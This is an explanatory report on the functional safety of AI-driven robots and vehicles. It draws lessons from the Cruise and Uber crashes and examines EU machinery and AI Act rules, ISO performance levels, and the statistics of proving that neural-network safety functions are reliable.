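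Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In November it recalled the collision detection software in up to 950 cars (NHTSA recall 23E-086). NHTSA's recall documents state that a car could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise also created a chief safety officer post that reports directly to the chief executive, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The chief executive resigned, and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)).

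An indoor robot could make the same mistake if it is programmed to clear the aisle or return to its charger after a bump. A horizontal laser scanner may miss someone lying on the floor, just as Cruise's scanners missed most of the woman. The robot usually has less reason to move, though, because it isn't blocking traffic or an ambulance.

Staying still can also do harm. When the Cruise car finally stopped, one of its tyres was on the woman's leg. A robot arm that has clamped a hand needs to release the pressure, and a robot that balances may be unable to hold still. Designers of indoor robots therefore need a separate fallback for contact that removes force without driving the robot farther, and staff need a way to free someone by hand.

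### Human supervisors who could not step in

In Tempe, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes.

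Even so, Uber's design gave her almost no help. No alert sounded when the car began to hold back its brakes, and the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The technical report on the Cruise crash puts a driver's typical reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. Adding 2.1 seconds for braking, a useful warning would have had to come four to five seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so no alert could have come in time, and the protection depended entirely on her noticing the woman without help.

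Research cited by the NTSB shows that the less often an automated system fails, the worse people are at detecting its failures. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators. Supervisors rarely checked the videos but still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year, so the true number was probably higher.

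Cruise relied on remote assistants in Arizona. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. If it had stayed still for even ten seconds, they could have told it not to move. The assistants' information also spread slowly within the company. The dragging became widely known among employees more than six hours later, when an engineer who had looked up the remote assistance data sent a message about it.

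A designer should count a supervisor as a protective layer only if the warning leaves enough time for a slow person to react and for the machine to stop. Engineers can test this with unannounced alarms on ordinary shifts and staged hazards on a closed track, using the slowest responses rather than the average. A calculation alone would have shown that Uber's design failed this test. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited driving shifts to four hours. It also cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduces the braking distance by about two thirds.

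People who supervise indoor robots are probably inattentive just as often, especially if one person watches many machines. But most of these robots don't need an answer within seconds. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s can stop in less than a second and wait, so a slow supervisor delays the work without making it less safe. A slow answer can be dangerous if the robot keeps moving while it waits.

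## Letting AI perform a safety function under standards and European law

In Tempe and San Francisco, the software that drove the car also had to recognise the danger and decide whether to stop. Road vehicles have their own laws, but a factory or warehouse robot designed this way will come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation allows AI to perform a safety function, but an outside body must assess it first. That body will have little basis for its assessment, because engineers have no accepted way to show that a neural network fails rarely enough.

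### Who assesses a learned safety function

Under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the assessment depends on the product. A notified body is an independent testing organisation that an EU country has authorised. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

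| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A safety component, or a system built into a machine, that performs a safety function with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" | Always a notified body |
| A conventional person detector or safety controller, sold separately | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
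| A robot arm whose AI only chooses movements, with conventional safety functions | The manufacturer |

The draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, confirm the first two rows. For a learned safety function, the notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check a single machine. If the function is built into a robot, the body assesses only the system that performs it. If a component has already passed, installing it in a machine doesn't require a second assessment.

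The regulation's stated reasons for this stricter treatment are that such systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. It also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. The robot must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to produce that data for a year.

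A self-evolving machine also must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". An integrator can define both for an arm that loads a press. The task of a robot that takes spoken instructions is much harder to define, and a definition such as "household work" would exclude almost nothing.

The risk assessment must also cover software updates that the manufacturer plans. Anyone else who changes a machine so much that it needs new protective measures takes on the manufacturer's duties, including doing a new risk assessment. A warehouse operator that retrains its robots' person detector on its own photographs could take on these duties.

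### Networks that stop learning before delivery

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", although the term determines which robots a notified body must assess. Developers usually train a person-detection network and freeze it before installing it. The certification company Intertek (2025) counts frozen networks as self-evolving because it takes the term to refer to the ability to adapt to new inputs, regardless of when the network learned it.

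The regulation's introductory notes partly support the opposite reading. They exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its responses, so it meets only the first condition. Intertek sells assessments and would benefit from a broad reading, but that reading fits the law's stated reasons better, since freezing a network doesn't make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data.

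For a detector sold separately, the answer may make little difference at first. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standard for AI exists yet under the regulation, so the manufacturer would probably need a notified body anyway. But on the narrow reading, a robot maker that builds its own frozen network into a robot could assess it without a notified body.

The Commission is preparing a guide that should help, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Notified bodies are also coordinating their practice. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) include one on learned safety functions.

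### How the AI Act fits in since July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which can include AI in the safety components of products. Under the original Act, robot makers would have had to meet these requirements as well as the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly.

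The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and serious incident reporting. Until harmonised machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act.

For about 18 months, then, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety functions under the regulation's general requirements alone. EUROGIP says the change reorganises obligations rather than removing them, but adds that its effect depends on what the Commission writes. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE campaigned for the change and welcomed it. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that a typical small or medium-sized firm saves up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year.

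The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and software meant only to improve performance or convenience doesn't qualify. A manufacturer might describe a network that decides when a robot may skip a stop as a productivity feature, but the network would still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The boundary will depend on individual cases. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offer a method for classifying products but no complete list.

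### What performance levels measure

A safety function fails dangerously if it doesn't work when someone needs it. Machine builders mostly use the performance levels of ISO 13849 to limit how often this may happen. Safety integrity levels (SIL) come from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | Matching SIL |
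|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | None |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 to 100 million hours | 3 |

SIL 4 is ten times stricter than SIL 3 and has no matching performance level. Most industrial robots need level d under ISO 10218.

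These rates work well for parts that wear out. Suppose a relay that cuts the power to a robot's motors sticks, on average, twice in a million hours. Identical relays stick at different times, so a manufacturer can measure the rate by running many of them. One relay alone is too unreliable for level d. An engineer can put two in a row, either of which can cut the power, and have the controller test both every 24 hours. The robot is then unprotected only if both stick between two tests. With a failure rate λ per relay and a test interval T, this happens at a rate of about

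λ²·T = (2 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

or once in 10 billion hours.

A network's mistakes follow a different pattern, which engineers call systematic. If it fails to recognise someone kneeling in a dark coat, it will fail again whenever it receives the same image, and so will every copy of it, so adding a second copy gives no protection. The number of failures per hour also depends more on the site than on the network. This error never occurs in a warehouse where nobody kneels, but it can occur 20 times an hour where pickers kneel at the bottom shelf that often.

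Conventional software has systematic errors too, and the standards don't assign them a failure rate. Instead, they require engineers to write a specification, trace each part of the program to it, and review and test the result. Much of this process can't be applied to a neural network, because it has no lines of code that correspond to "detect a kneeling person".

As a rough estimate, if one person an hour steps into the robot's path and the network misses 1 percent of them, the function fails dangerously once in 100 hours. That is 10,000 times too often for level d, which would allow the network to miss only one person in a million. Missing someone in a single image is less serious, because the next image follows within a fraction of a second, but successive images are so alike that a network often makes the same mistake in all of them.

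### TR 5469 and the unfinished TS 22440

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was the first international document on combining AI with functional safety. It covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as Bricher and Müller's cameras that locate people
- a conventional safety function that guards a machine controlled by AI, such as a laser scanner on a robot with a learned policy
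- AI that helps engineers design safety functions, such as the language model that Huang and colleagues used to draft a distance rule

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review the first using existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full could belong to the first class. A large VLA would very likely belong to the third, at least if a safety function depended on it alone.

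TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that an assessor could check. Its three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should supply them. ISO/IEC registered part 1, on requirements, in May 2024. Part 2 will contain guidance on the same three uses, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Even after TS 22440 is published, following it won't by itself create a legal presumption that a machine complies with EU law, because it isn't a harmonised standard.

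### Three million hours without a failure

Without an accepted method for examining a network, the obvious alternative is to run it and count its failures. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need this probability to be no more than 5 percent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

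The upper limit of level d is one dangerous failure per million hours, so n, the test time required without a dangerous failure, is about three million hours. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would take 300 days for level d and more than eight years for level e. One dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement for level d from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours.

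The hours also have to be logged under conditions that resemble real use, unlike Digit's hours behind barriers. Retraining restarts the count unless engineers can show that the old results still apply. Without that evidence, a developer who updates a network every three months could never finish the test with this fleet.

The test also raises an ethical problem, because people need protection while it runs. If a conventional system can protect them for three million hours, the factory may not need the network for safety.

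### Testing rare cases in simulation

A thousand simulators running at ten times normal speed can produce three million hours of testing in less than two weeks, but they can only reveal failures that occur in the simulated world. Suppose the simulation leaves out reflections from wet floors, which affect one in 100,000 people who enter the robot's path, and the network misses all of those people. If one person enters the path every hour, the network fails once every 100,000 hours. This is ten times the rate that level d allows, and the simulation will not show these failures however long it runs.

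Simulation is more useful for concentrating on cases that engineers already suspect are a problem. Suppose one person appears each hour, one person in a thousand is crouching, and the designer wants crouching people to account for no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The network may then miss at most one crouching person in 10,000. About 30,000 tests with crouching people and no misses would show this, whereas a random sample would need 30 million people to include that many crouching people.

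The method depends on a complete list of difficult cases and a good estimate of how common each one is, and the simulator can't supply either. The list comes from a hazard analysis, so it misses any case the analysis missed. Tests with real people or dummies also have to confirm that the network reacts to simulated figures as it does to real ones.

### Why two channels that share a camera are not independent

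Using two independent detectors would greatly reduce the testing needed. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same person only once in a million. Engineers could test each detector separately over about 3,000 approaches without a miss, instead of testing the pair over three million.

Now suppose both detectors are networks that receive images from one camera. Each still misses one person in 1,000, but in a tenth of those cases the cause is glare or dirt on the lens. Both networks then miss the person together. The other mistakes remain unrelated. The probability that both fail is

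0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

or one person in 10,000. The second network makes the system ten times better than a single network, when it should have made it a thousand times better. A shared cause behind a tenth of the misses has therefore cancelled 99 percent of the expected benefit.

The same effect limits the reliability of the two relays. If one fault in 50 affects both, for example because the cabinet overheats, they fail together about once in 25 million hours. That is about 400 times as often as if they failed independently, though still rare enough for level e. Relay makers can estimate this shared fraction from decades of experience, but nobody has comparable data for neural networks.

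Two cameras side by side don't solve the problem, because the same low sun can blind both. Networks with separate cameras may also have been trained on the same pictures, few of which show people kneeling, so both could miss a kneeling person. Pairing a camera with radar or a laser scanner is better because glare doesn't affect radar, but a stack of boxes can hide a person from all three. The channels also need separate power supplies and processors.

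Engineers can't establish by testing alone that two channels are independent. The 3,000 approaches for each detector measure how often it fails on its own, but measuring directly how often both fail together would take about three million approaches with both detectors. Engineers instead have to use the design to argue that the channels are independent, by listing everything they share and showing that none of it can disable both.

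### A simple monitor over the AI

The third way to avoid the testing problem is to assign the safety function to an independent protective stop, such as a laser scanner with a certified circuit, instead of the AI. The stop's failure rate then does not depend on the learned policy's failure rate. This is the second use in TR 5469. It also has a legal advantage, because the manufacturer can avoid the compulsory assessment of a learned safety function.

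The arrangement works only if the monitor can bring the robot to safety from any state the AI can put it in. The scanner's field must be long enough for the robot to stop in time at its highest speed and with its heaviest load. The robot must also be safe once it has stopped, which isn't certain for a humanoid.

AI can still contribute to safety above such a monitor. A network that recognises people could slow the robot before they reach the scanner's field. If it misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot as it would without the network, so nobody has to prove the network's failure rate. But if the network can cancel a stop or shrink the field, as when Halos cameras mute a forklift's sensors, it performs a safety function and its failure rate must be proven, even if its developer sells it as a way to save time.

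### The dispute over AI in safety functions

Some safety specialists want to rule out AI safety functions completely. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman argues that AI may guide how a robot moves but must never decide whether it stops before reaching a worker. He objects mainly because nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. He says the safety layer should follow defined logic that engineers can verify, and should work even when the AI has misread its surroundings. According to SupplyChainBrain, Bearman is an executive of Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, but his argument doesn't depend on his position there.

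The argument for letting AI perform a safety function is that simple sensors can't recognise what matters in a space people share with robots, so the robot stops needlessly or the factory keeps people out. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction* calls models that detect people the main driver of the next generation of warehouse safety. Food Logistics' *Context-Aware Safety* adds that a robot's limits should depend on its task and attachments, much as the rules for a human worker do. Both articles present the view of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls, and neither gives failure rates.

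One of Bearman's own examples supports the reply. He writes that in 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation, sending 24 workers to hospital. The safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. Bearman concludes that operators need a risk assessment for each site, which is reasonable. But a system that recognised the can might have prevented the accident, which a more reliable proximity sensor would not have done.

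Conventional sensors also have systematic blind spots, which their performance level doesn't account for. A level d scanner mounted at shin height can consistently miss someone lying on the floor without counting as faulty. But an engineer can work out from the height of the beam what the scanner will miss and plan for it, whereas a network's blind spots are usually unknown until someone finds them.

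In factories, designers can often avoid the choice by using a safeguard that needs no AI, such as a coded tool holder that signals to the safety controller when the arm has picked up a blade. Where such a solution exists, Bearman's rule is better, because nobody has shown that a network comes close to level d. In homes and public places, a robot may encounter hazards that carry no code, such as scissors on a kitchen table. If only a network can recognise them, banning it from safety functions leaves people unprotected from that hazard.

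In the briefing paper *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins proposes a single safety case for each application, rather than a ban or general approval. The case would combine ethics, the safety engineering of the whole system and evidence about the AI. It could credit a network with a limited reduction in risk. The process industry's IEC 61511 already has a similar rule, under which an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the safety standard can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Engineers need only about 30 trials without a miss to show that a network misses fewer than one pair of scissors in ten, provided that the trials represent the kitchens where the robot will work.
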